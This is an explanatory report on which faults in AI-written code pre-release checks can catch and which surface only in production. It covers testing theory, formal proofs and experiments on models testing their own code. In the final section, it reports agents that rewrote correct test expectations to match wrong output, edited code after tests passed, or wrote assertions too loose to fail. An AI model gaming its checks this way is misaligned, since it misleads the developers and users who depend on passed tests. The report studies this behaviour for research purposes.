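# Which errors in AI-generated code can be found before deployment, and which need real-world feedback

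## How model-written code is checked, and the kinds of defect it can contain

Large language models can write program code from a request in ordinary language. The first products completed a line or a function inside a programmer's editor. Coding agents, which spread from about 2024, handle whole tasks by reading a project's files, editing them, running commands and returning a finished change. Model-written code has faults, as human code does. Tests, automated analysis or review can find some of them before anyone depends on the code. Others are discovered only when customers complain, a service goes down or an attacker gets in. The division between these two groups affects how far a company can trust a change that has passed its checks, and whether a model could learn to write sound code from such checks alone.

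The question matters now because of the volume of AI-generated code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure is the company's count of its own work. The same account also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck there, which leaves more of the checking to machines.

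### The path from request to production

Suppose an online shop gives an agent this request: "Write a function that charges the customer's card for an order, with 20% tax, and add all card transactions to the daily sales report." The agent starts with the request, the files in the repository (the shared store of the project's code and its history) and what it learned in training. Nobody has run the new code yet, so there is no evidence of how it behaves.

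Running the code provides the first facts about how it behaves. The code-hosting company GitHub gives its Copilot agent a temporary development environment where it can run tests and linters, which are programs that flag suspicious code without executing it. A test gives a function an input and compares the result with an expected answer. When the agent writes both the function and the tests, the check is called self-verification. Self-verification adds facts about the code but none about the request, so an agent that misunderstood "all card transactions" will probably repeat the mistake in its expected answers.

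GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) lists the checks that run on the agent's code by default: the project's own tests and linter, a security analyser called CodeQL, the GitHub Advisory Database, a scan for secrets, and an automated Copilot review. The agent tries to fix any problems they find before it asks a person to look. Each tool can add knowledge that the agent may have lacked. Existing tests record what the software must keep doing, and the advisory database lists packages with known vulnerabilities. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) explains that the secret scan searches for API keys and tokens, which programs use as passwords with one another. These checks are independent to the extent that they don't share the agent's assumptions, so it is doubtful whether Copilot's review of its own code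 counts as independent. Administrators can also switch checks off, for example, GitHub suggests, because CodeQL may take too long on a particular project.

The agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposal to change the codebase, and a human reviewer reads it. The reviewer may know things that no file contains, such as that the finance team subtracts refunds from sales, or that the payment provider's documentation is out of date. Some developers skip this step. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reviews a style of work in which the developer describes what they want and runs the result without reading the code. In the most extreme case it covers, one developer keeps about a hundred agents busy on a single codebase and doesn't stop to read what they write. Running a program shows such a developer whether its visible behaviour is right, but doesn't reveal defects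 that have no visible behaviour, such as a leaked key.

If the reviewer approves, someone merges the change, which makes it part of the codebase. Deployment is a separate step that makes a version of the codebase available to users. Google's *Canarying Releases* uses the term "release engineering" for the work in between, which gets code from a repository into a running production system. Merged code may wait weeks for a release, sit behind a switch that nobody turns on, or never run at all. Anthropic's 80% is a share of merged lines, so it shows what the company accepted, not how well those lines worked.

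Careful teams deploy in stages. One way is canarying, which Google defines as "a partial and time-limited deployment of a change" together with its evaluation. A bad change then reaches only some users before the team withdraws it. The canary stage is likely to be the card function's first contact with real customers, real banks and the provider's live service. Full release then exposes the code to what only scale and time bring, including thousands of simultaneous orders, rare combinations of circumstances, motivated attackers, and the next developer who has to change it. Error logs, complaints, reverts and later fixes show what went wrong, and together they make up downstream feedback.

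### Seven kinds of defect

The agent's function might look like this in Python, with `provider` and `sales_report` set up elsewhere in the project:

```python
from decimal import Decimal, ROUND_HALF_UP

def charge(order):
    if order.paid:
        return
    amount = (order.net * Decimal("1.20")).quantize(Decimal("0.01"), ROUND_HALF_UP)
    reply = provider.charge(order.card, amount)
    if reply.status == "ok":
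        order.paid = True
        sales_report.add(amount)
```

Small variations on it are enough to illustrate seven kinds of defect.

| Kind | Definition | In the card-charging function |
|---|---|---|
| Build error | The code fails to compile or load, or refers to something that doesn't exist. | The line that imports `Decimal` is missing. Python stops with an error at the first charge. |
| Departure from the specification | The code contradicts something that the request or the project's documents state. | The shop's written rules say that half a cent rounds up. The code omits the rounding mode, and Python's default turns 10.125 into 10.12. |
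| Misread intent | The code fits the written request but not the requester's wish, because the request was ambiguous, silent or wrong. | The request said "all card transactions". The agent adds refunds to the sales total, and the shop wanted them subtracted. |
| Environment fault | The code rests on a false assumption about something outside it, such as an operating system or another company's service. | The provider's documentation promises the reply "ok" for every successful payment. The live service answers "pending" for some banks, and the order stays unpaid after the money has gone. |
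| Load or timing fault | The code works for one request at a time and fails under heavy traffic or an unlucky order of events. | A customer clicks twice, and both requests read `order.paid` before either sets it. The customer pays twice. |
| Security fault | The code lets someone see or do what they should not. | The provider's secret key stands in the source file. Anyone who can read the repository can use it to issue charges and refunds. |
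| Maintainability fault | The code works today but makes a later change likely to go wrong. | The refund function contains its own copy of the tax calculation. When the rate changes, a developer updates one copy and misses the other. |

The function as printed has the timing fault. Between reading `order.paid` and setting it, the program waits, perhaps for a second, for a response from another company's computer. If the customer clicks again during that wait, the order is still marked unpaid and the program starts a second charge. A test will pass if it calls the function only once, or calls it again after the first call finishes.

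The rows differ in what a checker must know to recognise the defect: the language and its libraries, the written rules, the requester's wishes, the outside world, the traffic, an attacker's options, or the likely future of the codebase. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a comparison of human and AI code, instead uses Orthogonal Defect Classification, which groups defects by the correction they require. That scheme suits a comparison across programming languages but suits this report's question less well. The rounding error and the double charge might each need a two-line correction, but a simple test with a fixed input exposes only the rounding error.

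*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) is the best available check on whether the table above is complete. In the edition that covers 126 studies up to June 2026, 106 studies reported functional bugs, 75 stability bugs, 61 syntax bugs, 37 system bugs and 12 bugs in test code, while 10 described bugs too vaguely to classify. Most of these bugs fit the table. Syntax bugs are build errors, and so are calls to functions that don't exist, which the survey classes as functional bugs. Stability bugs include performance and maintainability problems, which each have their own row, and crashes and poor error handling, which belong in different rows depending on their cause. System bugs, such as wrong configuration or missing permissions, are mostly environment faults.

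The survey differs from the table in a few places. Gao and colleagues count code that misses the user's intention as a logic bug, along with calculation errors. The table separates the two because a test written from the specification can catch a calculation error but will pass code that misreads the intent. In one study the survey covers, 34 practitioners who use language models for code found misunderstandings harder to fix than other bugs, and syntax errors the easiest. The table has no row for bugs in test code because they are defects in a check, not in the product, though they matter a great deal when one agent writes both. Gao and colleagues treat hallucination, the invention of plausible things that don't exist, as a cause of bugs rather than a kind of bug, which seems right. They left out studies that focus on security because other reviews cover them, so their survey neither supports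 nor contradicts the table's security row.

The counts show how many studies reported a category, which is a poor guide to how often the defects occur. Half of the studies relied on existing public datasets such as HumanEval and MBPP, which contain short, self-contained Python exercises. An exercise with no payment provider and no second customer can't reveal an environment fault or a double charge, so the low figure for system bugs may only reflect which code the researchers examined. The studies also found bugs by running code, by static analysis or by reading it, so they were unlikely to record faults that appear only in real use.

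A second taxonomy, by Tambon and colleagues, which is summarised in the human–AI comparison, includes misinterpretations, missing corner cases, hallucinated objects and wrong attributes. Missing corner cases are awkward to classify. This report treats one as a departure from the specification if any written text describes what should happen in that case, and as misread intent if no document does but the requester would still have wanted the case handled.

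### Three senses of "needs real-world feedback"

Developers often say that only production could have revealed a fault, but how true this is depends on why they lacked the information before release. Take the provider's undocumented "pending" reply. If the provider introduced it a month after the shop's release, the information was absent, and no earlier testing could have found it. If the reply had existed for years but appeared only with the cards of a few small banks, the information was costly, because the shop could have found it by opening accounts at every bank in the country, but no sensible shop would do that. If the provider's free test service returned "pending" whenever anyone asked for a delayed payment, the information was neglected, because the shop could have obtained it but nobody checked.

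If the information needed to catch a defect is absent before deployment, developers need staged release and monitoring. If it is available but takes too many resources to obtain, they need more efficient checks or a larger budget. If it is neglected, they need a person or program to look for it. The kind of defect doesn't always determine which case applies. A missing import is always a case of neglected information, because running the code once exposes it. In the refunds example, the information was neglected if one question to the shop would have cleared up the request, but absent if the finance team only works out what it wants once it sees the first report.

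In *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017) gave a rough estimate of how many faults that escape testing in human-written software are hard to find before release. They examined 119 bug reports from users of three plugins for Eclipse (a programming environment), the OpenOffice suite and a web content system called Nuxeo to determine why testing had missed each fault. They judged 70% of the faults inherently hard to detect in-house and attributed the rest to bad testing, which had neglected available information. For example, one plugin reported a conflict between two identical files, although detecting conflicts was one of its main functions.

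Only two of the faults in that 70%, both in Eclipse, came from conditions that nobody could have created before release. In one, a database plugin silently ignored classes that used lambda expressions, which Java added only after the plugin's release. The largest group escaped testing because there were too many combinations to try. In OpenOffice, for example, changing a paragraph in the Verdana font to bold italics made the text inside brackets disappear. A tester who thought to try this could reproduce the fault in seconds, but there are millions of equally reasonable things to try. Of the hard-to-find faults whose steps the team could count, 77% took three user actions or fewer to trigger.

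Gazzola and colleagues describe a group of "unknown conditions" that falls between information that is hard to obtain and information that testers neglected. For example, a version-control plugin failed on folders whose names end in a space. The researchers counted this fault as inherently hard to find because the specification never mentioned such names, but testers could have created such a folder on any office computer. Whether the information was hard to obtain or neglected depends on how easily a checker can think of odd names, and an agent that writes a hundred of them in a minute makes this easier. The 70% figure is therefore a judgement about the testing methods of its time, which the researchers made by hand for desktop and web software. They expect more irreproducible conditions in fields such as embedded software, where programs control physical devices.

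Evidence on current agents suggests neglect. For *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 pairs of pull requests from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first change introduced a defect and the second repaired it, a median of 88 days later. In one pair, from the Python testing tool Pytest, a contributor changed how Pytest recognises a virtual environment (a private set of installed packages) so that it looked for Python's standard marker file. Environments from conda, a widely used package manager, did not contain that file, so Pytest began to collect test files from installed packages. The change had passed review, and the regression surfaced 23 days after the merge. Anyone with conda on their machine could have seen this environment fault on the first day.

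Patel and colleagues gave eleven models the original tasks and ran the tests from both pull requests on the resulting code. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they completed the task and also avoided the later defect in only 14.8% of cases. When the researchers described the defect to five of the models and asked for a repair, they succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 19.9% without the description. All eleven models missed one defect that needed a single-line repair.

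The 91.2% shows that the models could write the repair, but not that the defect was easy to find. How the benchmark was built is better evidence on that point. Patel and colleagues kept a pair only if the later test failed on the code as it stood right after the earlier change, so a test capable of exposing the defect could have run on the day of the merge. But this requirement, together with a filter that kept only defects a language model judged foreseeable, removed most faults that depended on missing information. The benchmark therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all escaped faults resulted from neglect.

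Anthropic's figures come closer to showing what share of bugs can be found before release, though only for one company. In a retrospective analysis, it found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public service, before they reached production. The evidence needed to find that third was therefore available before release. Anthropic doesn't report a false-alarm rate or say whether the other two thirds depended on information that was missing or hard to obtain, or whether that particular reviewer just couldn't find them.

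A defect can also go unnoticed after release. Of the 83 hard faults in the sample that Gazzola and colleagues studied, 53% were silent, meaning that the program kept running and gave a user without special knowledge no sign that anything was wrong. In 129 of the 212 pairs that Patel and colleagues collected, the later test failed because the code returned a wrong result rather than crashing. For example, a shop's sales report could count refunds as income for months while every order still went through.

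## Theory: what a passed check can prove

A sales report that counts refunds as income can pass every test if the person who wrote the tests made the same mistake. How much a passed check proves depends on which things the checker compared, and a fault can go undetected in three places.

The implementation gap is between the program and its specification, the requirements that somebody wrote down. An example is a card function that rounds half a cent down when the shop's rules require rounding it up. The intent gap is between the specification and what the requester wanted. The refunds belong here, since the words "all card transactions" fit both readings. The environment gap is between where the check runs and the field, where the customers are. For example, the payment provider's test service might always return "ok" while its live service sometimes returns "pending". The environment also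 includes traffic, stored data and the people who send requests.

Narrowing one gap usually doesn't narrow the others. More tests based on the same written rules won't reveal what the finance team meant. Asking the team may clear that up, but it won't reveal how a bank in another country replies.

### The oracle problem

Every test needs a way to decide whether the program's output is right, which testers call an oracle. It may be a table of expected answers, an older program, a written rule or a person looking at a screen. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) describes the lack of automatic oracles as a bottleneck for automated testing. A short script can generate a million orders as test inputs in a few minutes, but somebody has to know what each customer should have paid. Elaine Weyuker pointed out in 1982 that for some programs nobody can know the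 right output in practice, often because people wrote the program to find an answer they didn't have.

Testers can detect some failures with almost no oracle, because crashing or failing to respond is wrong for nearly any program. Among the 83 hard-to-find faults that Gazzola and colleagues examined, 25 caused a crash, and in 14 more the program reported an error. A tester could notice the silent failures only by knowing what the output should have been.

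Testers can build an oracle without knowing the right answers. Metamorphic testing, one of the methods Barr and colleagues survey, checks whether outputs relate to one another as they should. For example, the shop's daily total should stay the same if the day's orders arrive in a different sequence. A program that loses the last order in the list would probably fail this test, and nobody would need to work out the true total. But a program that adds refunds instead of subtracting them would still pass. An oracle contains only the knowledge its author put in, so one built from the specification can't show that the specification is wrong.

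### What a proof covers

Tests run the code on some inputs. A formal proof is a mathematical argument that the code meets its specification on every input, and a program usually checks that argument.

Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So nobody can build an analyser that sorts all programs into those that sometimes charge a customer twice and those that never do. The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program never charges twice, or building an analyser that leaves some cases undecided or rejects some correct programs to be safe. It covers only behaviour, so it doesn't apply to a scan for a known secret key in the source text. For the automatic checks in a pipeline, it implies only that a fully general analyser of behaviour must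 have some false passes, some false alarms or some cases it can't settle.

The intent gap is a bigger limit on what a proof can do. Take this function for the shop's daily report, with the specification "return the sum of the amounts of all card transactions":

```python
def daily_total(transactions):
    total = Decimal("0")
    for t in transactions:
        total = total + t.amount
    return total
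```

The proof is by induction. Before the loop starts, `total` is zero, which is the sum of no transactions. If `total` equals the sum of the first *k* amounts after *k* rounds, the next round adds the next amount, and `total` equals the sum of the first *k* + 1. When the loop ends, `total` is therefore the sum of all the amounts, so the function meets its specification for every finite list of transactions. The proof is correct, but the function can still return the wrong total for the shop. If the shop stores a refund as a positive amount with the label "refund", then on a day with 100 euros of sales and 30 euros of refunds, the function returns 130 instead of the 70 the shop wanted.

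It does make an assumption about the environment, that addition is exact. Python's `Decimal` type keeps 28 significant digits by default, so the assumption is safe for a shop's takings. Other assumptions are less safe. Someone could prove that the card function from the first section charges each order once if each call finishes before the next begins, but the customer who clicks twice would still pay twice. Whoever writes the proof can include simultaneous clicks in the model, but only if they think of that case.

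A proof therefore closes the implementation gap for the environment that the prover described. This helps a lot because a reviewer can read a one-line specification more carefully than five hundred lines of code, though the reviewer still has to notice any mistake in the specification.

### How much a run of passed tests shows

Most code has no proof, and its users rely on tests. Suppose that a program fails on a fraction *p* of the requests it receives in real use, and that a tester draws *n* requests at random from that use. The probability that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes, and the usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

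- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

With 3,000 passes and no failures, the bound is 0.1%. If the service handles a million requests a day, the tests haven't excluded 1,000 failures a day. The program may have no faults, but 3,000 passes aren't enough to distinguish that from 1,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the tester needs three million passes with no failures.

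For software that lives depend on, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. A common requirement for flight-critical parts of an airliner is a failure probability of at most one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. By the same formula, the manufacturer would need three billion test flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years in the air. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods can't feasibly establish reliability at this level. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the decline in failures as developers repair faults, don't remove the need for excessive testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that requirements for the most critical software often lie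 at or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validation at its strictest safety level, but also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

An online shop needs far less than this, and a machine can run three million tests of a small function overnight, so the number of tests is less of an obstacle for ordinary software than it seems. It is harder to give each test a correct answer to compare with and an input drawn at random from real use.

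The faults that remain after testing also tend to be ones that rarely cause failures. In a 1984 study of software maintenance at IBM, Edward Adams modelled each defect as causing problems at its own rate. He found that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from fixing a fairly small number of high-rate defects, which were discovered early in the code's service life. He thought the typical user would do better to leave most defects found much later unrepaired until they caused trouble, since repairs can introduce new errors.

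Such defects are hard to test for. Suppose a program has a thousand faults, each of which causes a failure on one request in ten million. At a million requests a day, the program will fail about 100 times a day, yet a run of 3,000 random tests will find no failures about 74% of the time. If a test does reveal a fault and the developer repairs it, the failure rate falls by only 0.1%.

### Tests that do not resemble use

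The 3/*n* bound assumes that the tests come from the same mix of requests as real use. If they don't, the bound may not hold for real use, however many tests pass. If 2% of the shop's customers have cards from banks that trigger the "pending" reply, and none of the tests trigger it, the program fails 20,000 times a day, although 3,000 passes seemed to limit failures to 1,000 a day. Running more tests of the same kind would lower the bound without revealing the failure.

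An agent can also break the assumption by repairing its code until a fixed set of tests passes. The tests have then shaped the program, so passing them is no longer evidence from a fresh sample. Using a new random sample would restore the argument, as would hiding the tests from the agent, at least until someone reports the results to it.

A low failure rate in normal use is no evidence of security, because attackers choose their requests. If an input triggers a failure, an attacker can send it every time, even if ordinary customers would send it only once in a trillion requests. A count of passed checks also can't reveal the duplicated tax rule in the refund function, because the function gives the right output on every input until the tax rate changes.

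Developers mostly pick test cases that look likely to fail, such as an empty order or a card that expires today, rather than drawing them at random. This is often a better way to find faults, but nobody can estimate a failure rate from 200 passes on cases chosen this way. A staged release is better for estimating the rate and worse for finding faults. Its requests come from real customers, so they resemble actual use far more closely than invented ones do, at least for those customers in that week. The operators still need an oracle, though, because if they watch only for crashes, they will miss the wrong sales total.

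### Errors that the code and its check share

So far we have assumed that the test is correct. Now suppose that 10% of the programs an agent writes are faulty, and that a separate test misses 20% of faults, whatever their cause. Then 2% of the agent's programs (10% × 20%) ship with a fault.

Now suppose that half of the faults come from a misreading of the request, and that the test is based on the same misreading. The test misses all of those faults, which affect 5% of programs, and a fifth of the others, which affect another 1%. As a result, 6% of programs ship with faults, three times as many as before, although the test still catches ordinary slips at the same rate.

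More checks of the same kind help little. A second test that shares the misreading, and misses a fifth of the remaining slips, lowers the figure from 6% to 5.2%. A reviewer who reads the request independently and misses a fifth of all the remaining faults lowers it to 1.2%. The misreading can also do harm when the program is correct, because the test will reject it and the agent may then change it to fit the misreading. Only experiments on self-testing can show what share of real models' faults come from a shared misreading.

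Engineers had this argument about human programmers decades ago. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several people separately write the same program, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, they fail together on one in a million. Some advocates also wanted to avoid the oracle problem by running two versions on many inputs and accepting any output on which they agreed.

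In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each student received 15 sets of inputs with the expected outputs, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

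Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed, and the other four succeeded on more than 99%. But they failed on the same inputs far too often for their failures to be independent. On some inputs, eight programs failed at once. Even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs, independence would predict an eight-way coincidence less than once in 5,000 repetitions of the million-input experiment. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, quotes the paper's conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem, and when they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

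Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it. The design still leaves room for doubt. Most of the programmers had only a few months of work experience, all of them used Pascal, and nobody imposed a development method that might have made their designs more diverse. Two hundred random tests is also a weak acceptance test for safety software, and a more demanding one might have removed some of the faults that coincided, though the researchers considered it realistic. They counted a program as failing if any of 241 results was wrong, although only the final launch decision would matter in use. They also acknowledged in their conclusion that the experiment covered only one problem.

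These objections limit how far the size of the effect carries over to other projects. Engineers still need evidence of independence each time, because one careful experiment has shown that it can fail. Extra versions can still be useful. The flap control of the Airbus A310 compares two separately written programs and disconnects when they differ by more than a set threshold, which is sensible because at least one of them is then likely to be wrong. Agreement between versions is weaker evidence of correctness than disagreement is of error. All 27 students worked from one specification, so an error in it would have led them all to agree on the wrong answer.

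N-version programming has become attractive again because models can write code cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many implementations of one specification. But twenty-seven students with different educations still made overlapping mistakes. Several runs of one model share the same training, so their mistakes probably overlap at least as much.

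### Why faults escaped testing in practice

A fault could get past checks in the ways described above. Two studies of human-written software show how faults have actually done so, and their findings seem at first to disagree.

Gazzola and colleagues, who judged 70% of escaped faults inherently hard to find (see the first section), sorted their 119 faults by why testing had missed them. Their slides, *Testing In-The-Field* (2017), give the counts.

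| Why testing missed the fault | Faults | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many combinations to try | 60 | 50% | A plugin can't compare a file with a symbolic link (a pointer to another file) after the other file has moved. |
| Poor testing | 36 | 30% | The same plugin reports two identical files as conflicting. |
| Undocumented behaviour of the environment | 15 | 13% | One Java runtime reorders operations under heavy load, and a database plugin fails. |
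| Undocumented condition in the application | 6 | 5% | A routine turns some numbers into text in scientific notation, where the user expected plain digits. |
| Impossible to recreate before release | 2 | 2% | A plugin ignores classes that use a Java feature newer than the plugin. |

The largest group illustrates the sampling limit. Most of its combinations came from the state of files, operating systems and other things around the program, while user input accounted for only 18% of the group. Across all 83 hard faults, 78% involved some such element of the field. So a tester who varies only the function's arguments is sampling from the wrong space. In *Testing Software in Production Environments with Data from the Field*, Gazzola, Mariani and Orru (2022) later adapted the tests of two Java libraries to run on field data. The adapted tests executed 64% of the faults that the original tests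 had missed but exposed only 33% of the failures, so running the faulty code is evidently not enough to reveal the fault.

Developers often measure how thorough their tests are by the share of program lines that the tests execute. This measure doesn't account for missing code, such as code to handle folder names that end in a space. Such omissions may account for many of the bugs found after release. *An industrial study on the differences between pre-release and post-release bugs*, which covers 37 projects at the bank BGL BNP Paribas, classes about 82% of post-release bugs as omissions because fixing them involved adding code.

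*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014) is the more hopeful study. Yuan, Luo and colleagues randomly sampled 198 severe failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing or processing data across many machines. They concluded that 77% could be reproduced with a unit test, a small test of one part of a program. Although the failures had typically happened on large clusters, 98% needed no more than three machines to reproduce, and 90% needed no more than three input events.

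This fits the finding by Gazzola and colleagues that three user actions or fewer triggered most of their hard faults. The main difference is that Yuan and colleagues asked whether a developer could recreate the failure once the cause was known, while Gazzola and colleagues asked whether a tester could reasonably have thought of it beforehand. A fault can be easy to recreate but hard to anticipate. Yuan and colleagues make this point too, noting that when a failure needed several events, their order mattered in 88% of cases, and that the number of possible sequences is immense.

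Their results on the worst failures depend less on hindsight. In 48 of the 198 cases, all or most users lost access or data. Faulty error-handling code, which runs after something else has gone wrong, caused 92% of these catastrophic failures. Trivial mistakes in that code caused 35% of the catastrophic failures. In one system, for example, the handler contained only a logging statement and the comment "TODO", and a rare restart left jobs hanging on a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23%, any test that executed the faulty handler would have exposed the mistake. Simple testing or review could therefore have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures, without anyone having to guess the exact chain of events in production.

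The team built an analyser called Aspirator to check that the patterns were useful on code whose failures nobody had yet seen. Aspirator searches for the trivial patterns. On nine systems it found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice, and raised 115 false alarms. The team reported 171 of the findings, and developers confirmed or repaired 143. The developers of most of these systems already ran other analysers on every change, but those had missed the bugs.

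The contrast with desktop software is probably also partly due to the kind of failure. Nobody needs an oracle to notice that a whole cluster has stopped, and only one of the 48 catastrophic failures was an incorrect result, compared with 44 of the full 198. Yuan and colleagues also sampled only severe reports about mature systems, so their 58% doesn't apply to escaped faults in general.

Even among the catastrophic failures, 34% came from complex errors that the team couldn't suggest a way to find. In one such failure, a client machine with damaged memory reported almost every block of data it read as corrupt. The central server accepted the reports without checking the stored copies, and marked good data as lost for everyone. A tester could have simulated this on a few machines, but would first have had to think of a client whose damaged memory made good data look corrupt.

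## Experiments in which models test their own code

In the worked example above, 6% of programs shipped with a fault, mainly because the example assumed that half of all faults come from a misreading that is repeated in the test. Several research groups have recorded what happens when models test their own code. Their figures can be compared with that assumption, though each figure covers only some kinds of task.

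### The loop, step by step

An agent that checks its own work does so in a loop. The table shows this loop for the shop's daily sales report. The shop wants refunds subtracted, but the request was only for "all card transactions".

| Step | In the sales report | Source of new information |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | The agent reads "all card transactions" and decides to add refunds to the total. | The requester |
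| Write the code | The function adds up every amount. | None |
| Write the tests | The agent imagines a day with a sale of 100 euros and a refund of 30, and decides that the total should be 130. | None |
| Run the tests | Python stops because the line that imports `Decimal` is missing. | The Python interpreter |
| Read the failure | The agent concludes that it forgot the import. | None |
| Revise and run again | The agent adds the import. The function returns 130 and the test passes. | The Python interpreter |
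| Stop | The agent sees no failures and submits the code. | None |

The test might look like this:

```python
def test_daily_total():
    day = [sale("100.00"), refund("30.00")]
    assert daily_total(day) == Decimal("130.00")
```

Python computes the left side of the last line, and the agent wrote the right side. If the test passes, the two sides match, but 130 could still be the wrong total.

The compiler or interpreter reliably exposes build errors. Running the tests also exposes slips, where the agent's expected value is right but its code is wrong. The double charge, the leaked key and the other kinds of defect are harder to find this way, for reasons given in the first two sections.

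The agent can also misinterpret a failure. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) checked what Claude told its user while it built one software tool. Claude's statements were less accurate when it diagnosed the cause of a problem (89.3%) or proposed a design fix (79.4%) than when it reported or verified a fact (94.3%).

Even so, models do better when they can run and revise their code. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave six models 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which divides an object into small pieces to calculate how it bends or vibrates. Each model made five single-response attempts at each task, then five more with SimpleAgent, a small program that let it run Python and revise its work. The average success rate across the models was 59% without SimpleAgent and 70% with it. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained most, from 32.9% to 65.9%, and GLM-5.2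 least, from 57.6% to 60.0%. With OpenHands, a general-purpose agent framework, the average was only 63%, partly because 83 of the 510 runs reached a token or time limit.

Rereading code without running it adds no outside information, and the results are less consistent. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had three Claude models revise short functions without any tests. The share of correct functions fell from 38% to 25% for the smallest model, rose from 38% to 50% for the middle one, and stayed at 54% for the largest. The smallest model broke three correct functions and repaired none.

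### What 249 wrong submissions had in common

In the experiment by Hamdi and colleagues, 926 of the 1,020 agent runs ended with a submission, and 249 of those submissions (27%) failed an independent evaluation. The agent had done some checking in all 249 cases. To find out why the checks missed the faults, the researchers read failed runs and developed six categories, then had three language models label each case. A case could have several labels.

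| Weakness in the agent's checks | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of case | 182 | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tests a vibration program only on a perfect cube. |
| Generic consistency checks | 175 | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 treats the symmetry of a matrix as evidence that the whole calculation is right. |
| Assumption or error shared with the code | 71 | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misinterprets a material parameter, both in the code and in the expected results. |
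| Test changed to fit the code | 30 | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaces a correct expected stress with a calculation that matches its wrong output. |
| Code changed after the last test | 15 | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna edits a strain formula after its tests pass, and the new version gives negative accumulated strain. |
| Assertions too loose | 11 | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allows an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would pass. |

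The 28.5% figure is the closest available measurement of the shared misreadings in the worked example, where they accounted for five sixths of the faults that shipped. The measured share is much lower, probably in part because the task descriptions were long and precise. They specified the units, the order of the numbers and the meaning of each input, which left less room for misreading than a one-line request would. Because the descriptions were this precise, Kimi K3's misinterpretation counts as a departure from the specification. It also shows that code and its test can share an error even when there is a written specification.

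The figures also depend on the judges. The three models gave identical labels in only 104 cases, and GPT-6 Astra decided the other 145. The large gap between poor coverage and shared errors is probably real, but small differences between categories mean little. The boundary between categories can be unclear, since an agent may fail to test a situation for the same reason it failed to handle it in the code.

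### One failed case in full

GPT-5.6 Sol's vibration program is an example of poor test coverage. The task was to calculate step by step how a solid object moves after a constant force starts to act on it. The program had to divide the object into brick-shaped pieces. The agent received no ready-made helper functions, so it wrote the whole calculation itself.

The model then tested the program, but only on a unit cube aligned with the coordinate axes. All the tests passed, and the model submitted the code. The evaluation included an object made of distorted bricks, for which the program's output was wrong.

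A cube is an especially easy test for faulty code to pass. Finite element programs do part of their calculation on a standard cube, which runs from −1 to 1 in each direction, and convert the result to the real brick with a 3 × 3 matrix, the Jacobian. This matrix describes how the standard cube must stretch and skew to become the real brick. For the agent's cube, it has ½ in each diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere.

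Hamdi and colleagues report which evaluation the program failed but don't identify the faulty line. Suppose, for illustration, that the code swapped the rows and columns of the Jacobian. On the cube, the swapped matrix is identical to the original, so the program gives the right answer and would pass any number of further tests on cubes. On a skewed brick, the numbers off the diagonal are unequal, so swapping puts them in the wrong places and the program calculates the wrong strain (how much the material stretches).

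A better check would move the corners of a skewed brick as if the whole brick had stretched by 1% in one direction. The strain must then be 1% at every point, whatever the brick's shape. This expected value comes from geometry, so the agent wouldn't need a correct program to compare with. The check would take seconds, so this is a case of neglected information in the sense of the first section.

A different kind of test on the same cube might not have helped. On the same task, GLM-5.2 checked that its stiffness matrix was symmetric, that the object responded correctly when it moved without deforming, and that the cube's Jacobian had the right determinant. Its program also failed on the distorted bricks. A stiffness matrix built from swapped Jacobians would still be symmetric, so checking for symmetry can't rule out this error.

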